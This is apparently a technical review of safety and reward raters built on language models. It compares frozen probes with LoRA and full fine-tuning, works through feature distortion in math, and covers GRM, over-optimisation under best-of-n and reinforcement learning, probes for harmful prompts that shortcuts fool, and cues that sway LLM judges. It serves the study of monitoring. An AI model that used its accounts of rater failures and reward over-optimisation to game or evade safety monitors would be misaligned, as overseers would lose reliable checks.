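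With the better learning rates, LoRA scored 84.4% on the test data and full fine-tuning scored 84.1%. The 90% confidence interval for the difference was well within the 2-point equivalence margin the team had set in advance. So for this encoder, the learning rate explained the original gap. The team did not run the same search on the decoder, where the gap may have the same cause.

The choice of training text had a larger effect on the decoder. LoRA scored 78.7% when the decoder learned to write only a verdict, and 82.7%, level with full fine-tuning, when it also learned to write a one-sentence reason after the verdict. The reason can't influence a verdict that the model has already written, so it must have helped by changing the weights during training. A fixed sentence of similar length gave no gain (78.2%), while reasons written for other prompts with the same label gave a smaller gain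 (81.1%). Predicting a specific reason may force the hidden states to keep more detail about the prompt. The learning rate may account for part of the gain, because the verdict-only model improved by 1.7 points when Alderete and colleagues halved its rate.

Before fine-tuning, both models performed at chance when the researchers compared the probabilities of the words "safe" and "unsafe" (51.5% for the encoder and 48.0% for the decoder). Their hidden states may still have contained the information, because this result shows only that the direction between those two words did not work as a classification head without training. A probe trained on the frozen hidden states would have tested them more directly, but the study did not include one.

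He and colleagues compared frozen probes with LoRA raters at scoring whole exchanges of requests and answers. Their probe splits the text into overlapping windows of 16 tokens and averages the scores of the eight most suspicious windows. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe has 262,000 weights, while the LoRA rater adds about 90 million.

| Test data | Frozen probe | LoRA rater |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | 82.2 | 82.4 |
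| Chemical weapons | 76.3 | 66.4 |
| General high-stakes conversations | 66.5 | 74.0 |

The scores are log-space AUROC out of 100. The probe probably beat the LoRA rater on chemical weapons because fine-tuning fitted features of the synthetic training data that were missing from the test data, which came from elsewhere. The frozen model can't have contained more information than the LoRA rater could use, because a LoRA rater starts out identical to the original model and training could have left the useful hidden states unchanged.

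He and colleagues also found that LoRA beat full fine-tuning for every model and domain they tested. Alderete and colleagues found the opposite at their original learning rates, so neither ranking is likely to hold in general.

### Training a probe and adapters together

A developer can also attach a probe to a middle layer and train it together with LoRA matrices in the layers below. This is fine-tuning with the head placed lower than usual. Training can then change the hidden states if the probe can't predict the rating from them as they are.

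The difficulty is that, if the chatbot itself supplies the hidden states, the adapters also change what it writes. One remedy is to run the chatbot without the adapters and then process each answer again with them switched on, but this loses most of the probe's cost advantage. Another is to add a penalty to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{rating}} + \lambda\, D(P_{\text{original}}, P_{\text{adapted}})$$

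Here $D$ measures how far the adapted model's token probabilities have moved from the original ones, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. When $\lambda$ is zero, training can change the chatbot's writing without penalty. A large $\lambda$ limits training to changes in the hidden states that barely affect the next token.

Comparing this rater with a probe of the same design, trained on the frozen model at the same layer and with the same labels, would show what the adapters contribute. If the jointly trained rater predicted better even with a large $\lambda$, small changes to the hidden states that hardly affect the model's writing would be enough to make the rating easier to read.

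### Was the information missing or unreadable?

Training a more powerful probe than a linear head on a frozen model can show how much of the rating is readable before fine-tuning. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) tested this on Ouro, a 2.6-billion-weight model, using pairs of replies from which people had chosen the better one. A linear probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 new pairs, and a small nonlinear network picked it in 64.9%. About one point of this gain came from compressing the hidden states before training. When both probes used the compressed states, the nonlinear network still led by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.1), so the hidden states held a little information about preference that a linear probe could not use.

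Such small differences are easy to mismeasure. The first version of this single-author preprint reported 95.2% accuracy for a nonlinear evaluator and 84.5% for a linear probe, but Kirin has since replaced both figures with much lower ones. The evaluator had learned to favour whichever reply came first, which was always the preferred one in the original test. Its accuracy fell from 94.9% to 19.2% when the order was reversed. Kirin had also tested the probe on examples derived from its own training pairs.

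Kirin averaged the hidden states over tokens before training the network, which may have discarded useful detail. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, kept much more of that detail. They used questions with known answers to train a network with about 5 million weights to predict whether a frozen model's answer is correct. Its input is a compressed record of the final hidden states of all tokens, along with the attention weights from every layer. They compared it with a small nonlinear probe on the final answer token, using a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights.

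| Questions | AUROC, final-token probe | AUROC, full reader |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Academic subjects | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Both probes were nonlinear, so the gain probably came mainly from using more of the model's hidden states. Testing only the last token would have greatly underestimated what the frozen model contained. The study did not include a fine-tuned version of the same model, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning would have added.

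He and colleagues tried the reverse, leaving the probe alone and changing the model. They trained probes on ordinary text and tested them on text disguised with simple ciphers. AUROC was about 60%, not far above chance. They then fine-tuned the model with adapters to read the ciphers and applied the original probe without retraining it. AUROC rose to as high as 98.85%, close to the 99.90% it reached on ordinary text. The probe's direction had already been right, and the model had only been unable to turn the disguised text into hidden states that varied along it.

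This doesn't quite prove that the information was missing before fine-tuning. The probe had never been trained on disguised text, and a new probe might have found another direction that worked. Settling the question would require training new probes on disguised examples before teaching the model the cipher. If those probes also failed at every layer, including nonlinear ones, the information would be missing for practical purposes.

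The same approach would work for an ordinary criterion such as "gives no dangerous advice". A developer would take one model and one set of labelled answers, and train four raters: a linear head at each layer, a nonlinear reader that uses all the tokens, a model with only its last layer retrained, and a fully fine-tuned model. If the second or third rater matched the fourth, the information was present before fine-tuning but not linearly readable. If both did much worse than the fourth, even with many more labels, the information was probably missing. The frozen reward model of Yang, Ding and colleagues did worse than their fine-tuned one even with ten times as much data, which looks more like the second case, but they did not test a reader that uses all the tokens or a model with only its last layer retrained.

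The experiment needs a control, because a large enough reader could learn to rate answers from the words alone. The control is the same reader trained on the token vectors that enter the first block, before the model has processed them. Suppose the reader scores 80% on a middle layer and the fine-tuned model scores 82%. If the reader also scores 79% on the token vectors, pre-training contributed almost nothing beyond what the reader could learn by itself. If it scores only 60% on them, the frozen model's processing raised the score by 20 points, and fine-tuning added only 2 more.

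The developer could also use the result to decide what to spend money on. If the information is present, a better reader can extract it without changing the chatbot or running a second large model. Otherwise, the developer needs a more knowledgeable model or more labels.

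## Do the ratings hold on data unlike the training data?

Fine-tuning usually makes a rater more accurate on new data from the same source as its training data. On data from elsewhere, it can make the rater less accurate than a probe trained on the same model's frozen hidden states. Kumar and colleagues found this in image classifiers and attributed it to feature distortion, in which training changes the hidden states most for inputs like the training data, then fits one head to the changed states. A rater can also fail on new data because it has learned a shortcut, such as favouring long answers, but feature distortion can occur even when the training data contains no shortcut.

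### Results on images

Kumar and colleagues trained on six collections of images and tested on ten collections that differed from them. For example, they trained some models on sketches and tested them on photographs, clip art and paintings of the same things. They trained others on satellite images of North America and tested them on images of Africa and Europe. They also tried a third method, which first trains the head on the frozen model and then trains both together.

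| Method | Average accuracy, same source | Average accuracy, different source |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Head first, then everything | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher than the probe on images from the same source as the training data, but about 7 points lower on images from other sources. Training the head first and then fine-tuning had the best average on both.

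The probe's lead varied widely around the 7-point average. It was about 18 to 24 points on three of the ten test collections and 2 to 6 points on five others. Fine-tuning scored higher on the remaining two, which were designed to copy the training collection closely. The largest gap was for the models trained on sketches. The probe also scored higher on new sketches (89.4% to 84.5%), and Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images may have been too small, so the change of source probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

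### A worked example

Suppose $x_1$ measures how dangerous the advice in an English text is, and $x_2$ measures the same for a Portuguese text. The true danger score is $y = 2x_1 + 2x_2$. Pre-training has produced the feature $x_1 + x_2$, which treats the two languages alike. The only labelled example is an English text with $(x_1, x_2) = (1, 0)$, so its label is 2.

The rater computes

$$s = v\,(b_1 x_1 + b_2 x_2)$$

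where $v$ is the head and $b_1$ and $b_2$ both start at 1. A probe can change only $v$. It learns $v = 2$, which fits the training example, and it gives an equally dangerous Portuguese text at $(0, 1)$ a score of 2, which is correct.

Fine-tuning changes $v$, $b_1$ and $b_2$ together. Take the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}e^2$, where $e = v b_1 - 2$ is the error on the training example, and assume that training takes infinitely small steps (gradient flow). The three numbers then change at the rates

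$$\frac{dv}{dt} = -e\,b_1 \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = -e\,v \qquad \frac{db_2}{dt} = 0$$

The weight $b_2$ never moves, because $x_2$ is zero in the training example. The other two move together in a way that keeps $v^2 - b_1^2$ constant:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\left(v^2 - b_1^2\right) = 2v(-e\,b_1) - 2b_1(-e\,v) = 0$$

If the head starts at 0, this quantity starts at $0 - 1 = -1$ and stays there. Training ends when the rater fits the example, so $v b_1 = 2$. Substituting $v = 2/b_1$ gives

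$$\frac{4}{b_1^2} - b_1^2 = -1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad b_1^2 = \frac{1 + \sqrt{17}}{2} \approx 2.56$$

So $b_1 \approx 1.60$ and $v \approx 1.25$. The feature is now $1.60x_1 + x_2$, and the Portuguese text scores 1.25 instead of 2. A developer who flags every text that scores above 1.5 would catch the dangerous English text but miss the Portuguese one. The developer couldn't detect this error from the training data, because the probe and the fine-tuned rater both fit it exactly.

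Stopping early doesn't help, because the Portuguese score equals $v$, which climbs from 0 towards 1.25 and never reaches 2. If $v$ reached 2, the constant quantity would force $b_1$ up to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.24$, and the English score would be 4.47. Kumar and colleagues' proof for larger linear networks uses the same idea. The head has to move a long way to fit unseen inputs, and moving that far also changes the features of the training inputs too much.

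They used images to check the claim about early stopping. They chose the learning rate and the stopping point using the test data from the different source, which a developer could not normally do. Fine-tuning still averaged 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the probes.

### Why training the head first can help

If the head in the example starts at the probe's value of 2, the error is zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Starting points in between give partial protection. A head that starts at 1 ends at 1.41, and one that starts at 1.5 ends at 1.65.

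Fine-tuning has nothing to add in that example, because the pre-trained feature is already perfect. To see how training the head first can combine the strengths of both methods, add a second labelled language, Spanish, with input $x_3$. Dangerous texts in all three languages should score 2, but the pre-trained feature is $x_1 + x_2 + 0.8x_3$, which is slightly weak on Spanish. The constant quantity is now $v^2 - b_1^2 - b_3^2$, and the same method gives these scores:

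| Method | English (labelled) | Spanish (labelled) | Portuguese (unlabelled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe | 2.20 | 1.76 | 2.20 |
| Fine-tuning from a zero head | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.46 |
| Head first, then everything | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.20 |

The probe's fit is a compromise between English and Spanish. Fine-tuning fits both but scores Portuguese much too low. Training the head before fine-tuning also fits both, and it scores Portuguese about as well as the probe does. Kumar and colleagues' proof that this method avoids distortion covers only perfect pre-trained features, where the probe alone would be enough. The evidence for using it with imperfect features is experimental.

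In their measurements on images of animals, training the head first moved the features about a twentieth as far as ordinary fine-tuning did, as the theory predicts. There is weaker evidence that ordinary fine-tuning moves the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones. Features moved by an average distance of 0.0188 for images from the training source and 0.0167 for images from other sources, a difference of about 13%. In the worked example the Portuguese feature doesn't move at all, but in a real network almost every new input has something in common with the training data, so its features usually move too.

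### When fine-tuning should win

In the theory, a frozen probe does better than fine-tuning only if the pre-trained features are good and the new data is very different from the training data. If the pre-trained feature in the first example were $x_1 - x_2$, the probe would give the dangerous Portuguese text a score of −2. Fine-tuning would give it −1.25, which is also badly wrong but closer to the correct score of 2. Training the head first would preserve the probe's mistake.

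Kumar and colleagues tested both conditions. On animals from a different source, the probe beat fine-tuning by 82% to 78% with the original model, but fine-tuning beat the probe by 71% to 66% with an older pre-trained model that had worse features. When the new images closely resembled the training images, fine-tuning beat the probe by 92.3% to 82.7%, and training the head before fine-tuning did slightly better, at 93.5%.

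How well a text rater works on new texts therefore depends on whether the pre-trained hidden states already represent the criterion in the same way for those texts as for the labelled ones. This may be true for Portuguese texts if the model was pre-trained on a lot of Portuguese, but it probably isn't if there was very little, and the developers would then need labelled Portuguese examples.

### Head-first training on a language model

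*Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (Tomihari and Sato, 2024) reports that head-first training of RoBERTa, an older encoder model, beat ordinary fine-tuning on test data from the same source as the training data and from other sources. The data from other sources came from a benchmark of sentiment datasets that includes product reviews and tweets.

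They also found that the hidden states move less partly because training the head first makes its weights much larger. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the size of the head's weights grew from 0.78 to 31. Ren and colleagues had already pointed out the other reason, which is that training the head first leaves smaller errors for fine-tuning to correct.

The two-language example shows why size matters. In a small training step, $v$ changes in proportion to $b_1$, and $b_1$ changes in proportion to $v$. For each unit that the English score moves, the feature weight $b_1$ therefore moves by

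$$\frac{v}{v^2 + b_1^2}$$

With $b_1 = 1$, this is 0.4 when $v$ is 2 and about 0.1 when $v$ is 10. A large head turns a small change in the feature into a large change in the score, so the feature doesn't have to move far. When Tomihari and Sato rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller changes in the hidden states.

Training the head first is still necessary with LoRA. In their analysis of a simplified network, LoRA changes the features in nearly the same pattern as full fine-tuning, apart from a constant factor. On the sentence-pair task, the hidden states moved by an average of 10.6 with ordinary LoRA and 4.6 when the head was trained before LoRA was applied.

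A large head can make a rater overconfident. A rater is well calibrated if, among the answers it gives an 80% chance of being safe, about 80% are safe. On the sentence-pair task, the average gap between predicted and actual rates was 11.9 points with ordinary LoRA and 18.1 with head-first LoRA. With full fine-tuning, the gaps were nearly equal, at 21.2 points for the ordinary method and 21.7 for the head-first method.

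Temperature scaling largely repairs this. It divides every raw score by a constant $T$, which the developer chooses using held-out labelled data. A raw score of 4 gives a probability of 0.98, but with $T = 4$ the score becomes 1 and the probability falls to 0.73. The ranking of answers stays the same, so AUROC doesn't change. Temperature scaling reduced the LoRA gaps to 6.2 points for the ordinary version and 5.7 for head-first. But Tomihari and Sato chose $T$ on data from the same source as the test data. A $T$ that suits English answers about painkillers may leave the probabilities wrong for Portuguese answers about herbs.

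### Keeping the token-prediction loss

Yang, Ding and colleagues had a different way to limit distortion, which was to keep training the token-prediction head of their reward model. The loss of this Generalizable Reward Model (GRM) is

$$L = (1 - \alpha)\,L_{\text{reward}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{text}}$$

In the main version, $L_{\text{text}}$ rewards the model for assigning a high probability to the preferred answer in each pair. $\alpha$ was usually 0.01, and accuracy on data from other sources was lower when it was 0 or 0.1.

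They trained on pairs from Unified-Feedback, a large collection of preferences, and tested on two other sets. HHH-Alignment tests whether a rater prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers. MT-Bench contains people's choices between answers to a fixed set of questions. The table gives accuracy for the 2-billion-weight model. (The frozen rater has a small nonlinear head, and the fine-tuned raters use LoRA.)

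| Training pairs | Rater | Same source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Frozen | 62.2% | 68.8% | 67.6% |
| 8,000 | Fine-tuned | 66.1% | 65.1% | 67.7% |
| 8,000 | GRM | 69.0% | 71.9% | 69.8% |
| 40,000 | Frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| 40,000 | Fine-tuned | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |
| 400,000 | Frozen | 63.8% | 66.4% | 69.5% |
| 400,000 | Fine-tuned | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
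| 400,000 | GRM | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |

With 40,000 training pairs or more, the frozen rater was less accurate than the fine-tuned one on every test, including those with data from other sources. This is compatible with the opposite finding by Kumar and colleagues, which applies when the pretrained features are good. The frozen rater got only about 64% right even on data from the training source, so its hidden states were a poor basis for judging which answer people would prefer, at least with the head Yang and colleagues used.

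The new data may also have been too similar to the training data to cause much distortion. HHH-Alignment and MT-Bench both consist of answers to chat prompts, as does much of Unified-Feedback, and 400,000 training pairs cover most kinds of chat. Although HHH-Alignment is out-of-distribution for the fine-tuned rater, the rater was more accurate on it than on new pairs from its own training source.

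With 8,000 pairs, the frozen rater beat the fine-tuned one by 3.7 points on HHH-Alignment. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence of feature distortion, which a larger dataset can outweigh. The evidence is weak because the two raters tied on MT-Bench. The frozen rater's score on HHH-Alignment was also 2.4 points lower with 400,000 pairs than with 8,000, which suggests that differences of a few points on this test may be noise.

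GRM's gain on HHH-Alignment is more convincing, because it beat ordinary fine-tuning by 6.4 to 8.4 points at all three sizes. It is less clear whether reduced distortion caused the gain. GRM was also more accurate on data from the training source, so the text loss may simply prevent overfitting. The text loss also uses the same preferred answers as the reward loss, so it protects the hidden states for other kinds of text only indirectly.

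Averaging the scores of three separately trained reward models takes more compute than GRM, and with 400,000 training pairs it came close to GRM's results. It scored 76.8% on HHH-Alignment and 73.7% on MT-Bench, slightly ahead of GRM on MT-Bench. With 40,000 pairs it scored only 72.2% and 71.1%.

RewardBench, a benchmark that covers several kinds of answer, shows where the gains came from. These results are for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model with a linear reward head:

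| Category | 40,000 pairs, fine-tuned | 40,000 pairs, GRM | 400,000 pairs, fine-tuned | 400,000 pairs, GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard chat | 50.7% | 52.4% | 52.4% | 54.6% |
| Safety | 74.7% | 81.5% | 86.7% | 86.3% |
| Reasoning | 57.9% | 82.5% | 69.5% | 79.2% |

Most of the improvement was in reasoning. On safety, GRM helped the larger model a lot with 40,000 pairs and not at all with 400,000. The smaller model still gained 6.5 points with 400,000 pairs, so when a developer has plenty of labels, keeping the text loss may or may not improve a safety rater.

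### When using the rater changes the data

Using a rater to select a chatbot's answers or to train the chatbot can also produce answers unlike any in the rater's training data, because both methods favour whatever the rater scores highly. The rater's scores can then keep rising while true quality falls, which is called over-optimisation.

To test this for GRM, Yang and colleagues used the scores of a 7-billion-weight reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, as a stand-in for true quality. They labelled 20,000 examples with this model and trained new raters on those labels, using base models of 2 and 7 billion weights. They then measured whether answers that the new raters scored highly also scored well with the original reward model.

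In best-of-$n$ sampling, a chatbot writes $n$ answers to each prompt and the rater picks one. The usual measure of how far this moves the chosen answers from the chatbot's ordinary ones is

$$\text{KL} = \log n - \frac{n - 1}{n}$$

Yang and colleagues raised $n$, the number of answers per prompt, from 1 to 405, which takes this measure from 0 to 5. With some of the ordinary raters, the true quality of the chosen answers levelled off or fell once the measure passed 4, at an $n$ of about 150, although the raters' own scores kept rising. With GRM, true quality kept rising too. Among raters built on the larger base model, GRM improved true quality by 1.5 and the ordinary reward model improved it by 0.5, on the stand-in's scale.

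The gap was wider under reinforcement learning, where the chatbot is trained to earn higher scores. True quality rose along with the score when GRM was the rater, but began to fall early in training with ordinary raters. GRM was also more robust than ordinary raters when the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in 25% of the training pairs.

This test was harsh in one respect, because Yang and colleagues removed the penalty that developers usually add to keep the chatbot close to its starting point. But the raters had learned from the same model that later judged them, which made the test easier. If that model scored bad answers highly, the experiment would count them as good throughout, so the results don't show whether people would have liked the answers.

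### New wordings, languages and subjects

More recent tests use data that differs more from the training data. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reward models from six language models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained one set on UltraFeedback, a collection of general chat preferences, and another on RewardMATH, which contains answers to math problems. Guessing which of two answers is better would give 50% accuracy.

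| Training data | Same source | Different wording | Different subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | 75.2% | 66.5% | 62.1% |
| Mathematics | 97.1% | 98.8% | 50.5% |

The chat raters lost about a third of their advantage over guessing on test answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish. They lost about half of it when the subject changed to mathematics and code.

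Some of the loss from rewording may come from the test rather than the raters. If one answer in a pair was better because it was more clearly written, paraphrasing both with GPT-4.1 could make them equally clear, and the original label would no longer fit. The researchers also translated only the answers, and few real users write in English to get a reply in French.

The mathematics raters also worked well on a different set of mathematics answers, but they did no better than guessing on chat and code, where both the subject and the criterion had changed. A rater trained to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones has not been trained to judge which of two chat replies is more helpful. An accuracy of 97% on the training source did not predict this failure.

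Why does a rater with a head cope with some changes of wording? Razin and colleagues worked out how one training step on a pair changes the score of some other answer, assuming for simplicity that the hidden states stay fixed. If the other answer has hidden state $\bar{h}$, its score changes by

$$\Delta r = \eta\,(1 - q)\;\bar{h} \cdot (h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}})$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $q$ is the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. The words of the new answer matter only through its hidden state.

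Suppose the chosen answer is at $(2, 1)$ and the rejected one is at $(0, 1)$, so their difference is $(2, 0)$. Paraphrases of these answers at $(1.8, 0.7)$ and $(0.2, 0.8)$ have dot products of 3.6 and 0.4 with that difference, so training pushes their scores apart almost as strongly as those of the original pair. A working program at $(0.5, 3)$ and a broken one at $(0.4, 3.2)$ have dot products of 1.0 and 0.8, so the same training barely separates their scores.

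In a small controlled test, the researchers trained raters to prefer hand-written replies that agreed with a statement over replies that disagreed. The raters then ranked paraphrases of those replies with 100% accuracy. Implicit reward models, which have no reward head, ranked only about 2% correctly. They score an answer by how much training has increased the model's probability of writing it, so raising the score of one wording can lower the score of another with the same meaning.

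Models with a head did worse than implicit models on new subjects. After training on general chat, the implicit models scored 72.0% on mathematics and code, almost 10 points higher. Razin and colleagues don't establish why. A developer who expects new subjects more than new wordings therefore can't assume that a head is the safer choice.

### Do the two remedies help current models?

Nobody seems to have settled this. The evidence for head-first training comes from image classifiers and a small encoder, and the evidence for GRM comes from decoders with 2 to 8 billion parameters, released in 2024 or earlier. Razin and colleagues compared ways of computing a reward, not ways of protecting the hidden states.

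The remedies may matter more now. Kumar and colleagues predicted that the probe's advantage on unfamiliar data would grow as pre-training improved, because fine-tuning would have better features to damage. The 2026 results of He and colleagues partly fit this prediction. Their frozen probe beat a LoRA rater on chemical weapons, but the LoRA rater did better on general high-stakes conversations, so better pre-training hasn't made fine-tuning harmful in general.

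Head-first training might help a rater less if it answers with an existing token such as "safe" or "unsafe", because its head doesn't start from random weights. This depends on whether the existing direction is already useful. In the two models that Alderete and colleagues tested, it performed at chance before training, so such a rater could have the same problem as one with a random head.

Both remedies are at least easy to try. Training a head on a frozen model takes little time compared with fine-tuning, and GRM needs no extra data and only one reward model. To compare them with ordinary fine-tuning, a developer can apply each method to the same model with the same labels, then test the results on a few hundred labelled answers in a language or subject left out of training.

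## Do the hidden states track the criterion or something correlated with it?

A rater can rank answers correctly for the wrong reason. Suppose one correctly marks the fluent reassurance about warfarin as dangerous. That success could support three different claims:

- Decoding: a probe can recover the label "dangerous" from the hidden state.
- Influence: changing a certain part of the hidden state changes the rating.
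- Use: the rating depends on that part because it represents danger, and not because it represents something that usually goes with danger.

Accuracy on new examples is enough to show that danger can be decoded from the hidden state. Showing that the hidden state influences the rating requires altering it while the model runs and checking whether the rating changes. Showing that the model uses danger itself, rather than features that usually accompany it, requires cases where one is present without the other.

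With a linear head, simple algebra shows how decoding and influence differ. Let $p$ be a direction of length 1 along which a probe can read how long an answer is. Removing that direction from the hidden state gives $h - (p \cdot h)\,p$, so the score changes by

$$\Delta s = -(p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

Take $h = (3, 2)$ and $p = (0, 1)$. If the head's weights are $w = (1, 0)$, then $w \cdot p = 0$ and the score is 3 both before and after the removal, even if the second coordinate records length perfectly. If $w = (1, 0.5)$, the score falls from 4 to 3. (In a lower layer, the blocks above could still carry the information to the head, so there the algebra is not enough and one has to run the model.)

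### How a shortcut passes a test

Suppose the longer answer is the better one in 900 of 1,000 training pairs. Compare a rater that measures only length with one that judges the criterion itself and gets it right 80% of the time:

| Test pairs | Length rater | Criterion rater |
|---|---|---|
| The 900 where the longer answer is better | 100% | 80% |
| The 100 where the shorter answer is better | 0% | 80% |
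| All 1,000 | 90% | 80% |
| A new set where length is uninformative | 50% | 80% |

A developer who compared the two on test data from the same source would choose the length rater. Reporting accuracy separately for the 900 and the 100 would expose the problem, but the developer would know to split the data that way only if they had already thought of length.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed in *False Sense of Security* that frozen probes for harmful prompts can fail in the same way. They trained each probe to separate one dataset of harmful prompts from one dataset of harmless prompts, and accuracy on new prompts from the same two datasets was above 98%. But when they tested harmful prompts from other datasets, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B caught 0.5% of the prompts in one and 0.4% in another, where a coin flip would have caught half. This is probably because the harmful training prompts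 were questions, while the harmless ones and the new harmful ones were mostly instructions, so the probe could have learned to tell questions from instructions.

### Controls on the training data

A developer can shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure. Any accuracy above chance must then come from the procedure itself. For example, choosing the best of 80 layers on the test data inflates accuracy, since the best of 80 independent guessers typically gets about 62 out of 100 yes/no questions right. But shuffling cannot detect a shortcut, such as using length to predict quality, because it breaks the link between length and label as well as the link between quality and label.

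Another control is a classifier that receives only surface features. Wang and colleagues used naive Bayes on counts of words and short phrases. It scored between 84% and 100% on the same tasks as their probes, usually above 95%.

Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, applied this control to reasoning. They used Llama-3.1-8B to compute hidden states for 1,000 texts that had earned a high reward in reinforcement learning and 1,000 that had earned a low one. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each hidden state as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some features separated the two groups cleanly, though the researchers had selected them for doing so.

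A classifier using only word and phrase frequencies also separated high-reward from low-reward texts, with an AUROC of 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts. Three structural cues (length, a closed reasoning section and a boxed final answer) gave 0.70, though this figure varied a lot between splits of the data. Length alone gave 0.60. Of the high-reward texts, 99% had a boxed answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly recorded whether a solution was complete. Completeness is relevant to quality, since an unfinished solution is worse, but it is much easier to detect than a faulty step.

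Hidden states can also be much more informative than surface features. *Regime-Conditional Verification*, a 2026 study of safety classifiers, used probes on a classifier's internal state to find unsafe texts that the classifier had missed. The probes caught 29% to 81% of the missed texts across six combinations of classifier and dataset. A separate classifier given only surface features of the text caught 7% to 56%, at least 21.6 percentage points fewer than the probes in every combination.

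If a classifier that uses only surface features, such as word counts, does nearly as well as the rater, the rater could have got most of its accuracy from those features, but it may have used others. If the classifier does much worse, its features can't explain the rater's accuracy. Subtler correlates still might, because a language model represents tone, argument structure and much else that word counts miss.

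A stricter control removes surface features from the hidden states before fitting the head. Suppose a coordinate $c$ is 1 for good answers and −1 for bad ones, and $\ell$ is 1 for long answers and −1 for short ones. Good and bad answers are equally common, as are long and short ones, and $c$ and $\ell$ agree for 90% of answers. The best linear prediction of $c$ from length is $0.8\,\ell$, which leaves

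$$c - 0.8\,\ell$$

Removing length would shrink a coordinate that recorded only length to zero, so a head could no longer use it. The coordinate that records quality would also shrink, from ±1 to ±0.2, in the 90% of answers where quality and length agree, so a little noise could hide it. A drop in accuracy after the removal therefore doesn't prove that the rater had relied on length.

The method also removes only the features that researchers measured. When Nagilla and colleagues deleted digits and answer-formatting words from their texts, the word-based classifier still reached an AUROC of 0.83, because the remaining words were just as informative.

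### Paired edits

Editing the text tests a rater more directly. Some edits change how well the text meets the criterion but leave the wording almost the same, such as turning "you can take ibuprofen" into "you can't take ibuprofen". Others change only surface features, as in Kirin's reversal of the order of replies. If the rater tracks the criterion, its score should change after the first kind of edit but not the second.

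Wang and colleagues used both kinds. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of prompts while keeping their structure, so that a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions. The table shows how often the probes were correct on prompts from AdvBench, a set of harmful requests.

| Model | Original (harmful) | Harm removed | Harm removed, then paraphrased |
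|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes still flagged about three quarters or more of the prompts after the harm was removed, and stopped flagging most of them once the phrasing changed. They also wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless prompts that contained alarming words, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

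This is strong evidence that these probes relied on phrasing and trigger words, but weaker evidence about what the hidden states contain. Every harmful training prompt came from one dataset and every harmless one from another, so phrasing predicted the labels almost perfectly, and minimizing the loss did little to make the probe detect harm instead. Adding the bread prompts to the training data, labelled harmless, would show whether a linear head can detect harm when phrasing no longer predicts the label.

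Paired edits can rule out a particular shortcut, but only if someone thought to test for it. Each edit must also change only the feature being tested, and a paraphrase can change an answer's quality as well as its wording.

### Steering an unfair judge

In steering, researchers add a multiple of a learned direction to the hidden state while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, used steering to study why language models change their scores in response to cues unrelated to an answer's content. Their seven judges were GPT-4.1, GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3-14B, Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. These generative judges wrote scores from 1 to 10 and had not been fine-tuned on criterion labels, so the results apply only indirectly to fine-tuned raters.

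The researchers took answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks and added seven types of cue, each in a flattering and an unflattering version. One unflattering cue was a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. Unflattering cues lowered the average score by 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and by up to 0.94 points for Qwen3-14B. The effects ranged from −0.35 to −0.65 in Cohen's $d$, which divides a difference in averages by the spread of the scores. Flattering cues had little effect overall.

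Some of these cues might be fair evidence, since a judge that can't check an answer has some reason to take 87% of reviewers seriously. But the smaller Llama's average drop of 0.94 points when a note attributed the answer to someone such as an extremist is harder to defend.

In the three models whose hidden states the team could examine, the last token's hidden state for unaltered answers formed a tight cluster, and the cues moved the hidden state away from it. At layer 25 of the smaller Llama, each type of cue moved the hidden state along about three to five main directions. The team estimated these directions in two ways, from the average shift and from the boundary between altered and unaltered answers. The cosine similarity between the two estimates was 0.55 to 0.65, which is far above chance but still corresponds to an angle of 50 to 57 degrees.

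A classifier could distinguish altered from unaltered answers with an AUROC of about 0.97, including cases where the judge's score had not changed. That is decoding without influence, and it is unsurprising, since the altered texts contain different words. The steering experiments on the smaller Llama provide the evidence of influence. The first three columns of numbers show how far steering moved the scores of unaltered answers, in points on the 10-point scale. (The measure is the Wasserstein distance, which equals the change in the average when all scores move the same way.)

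| Unflattering cue | Cue's own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction | Bias removed by reverse steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
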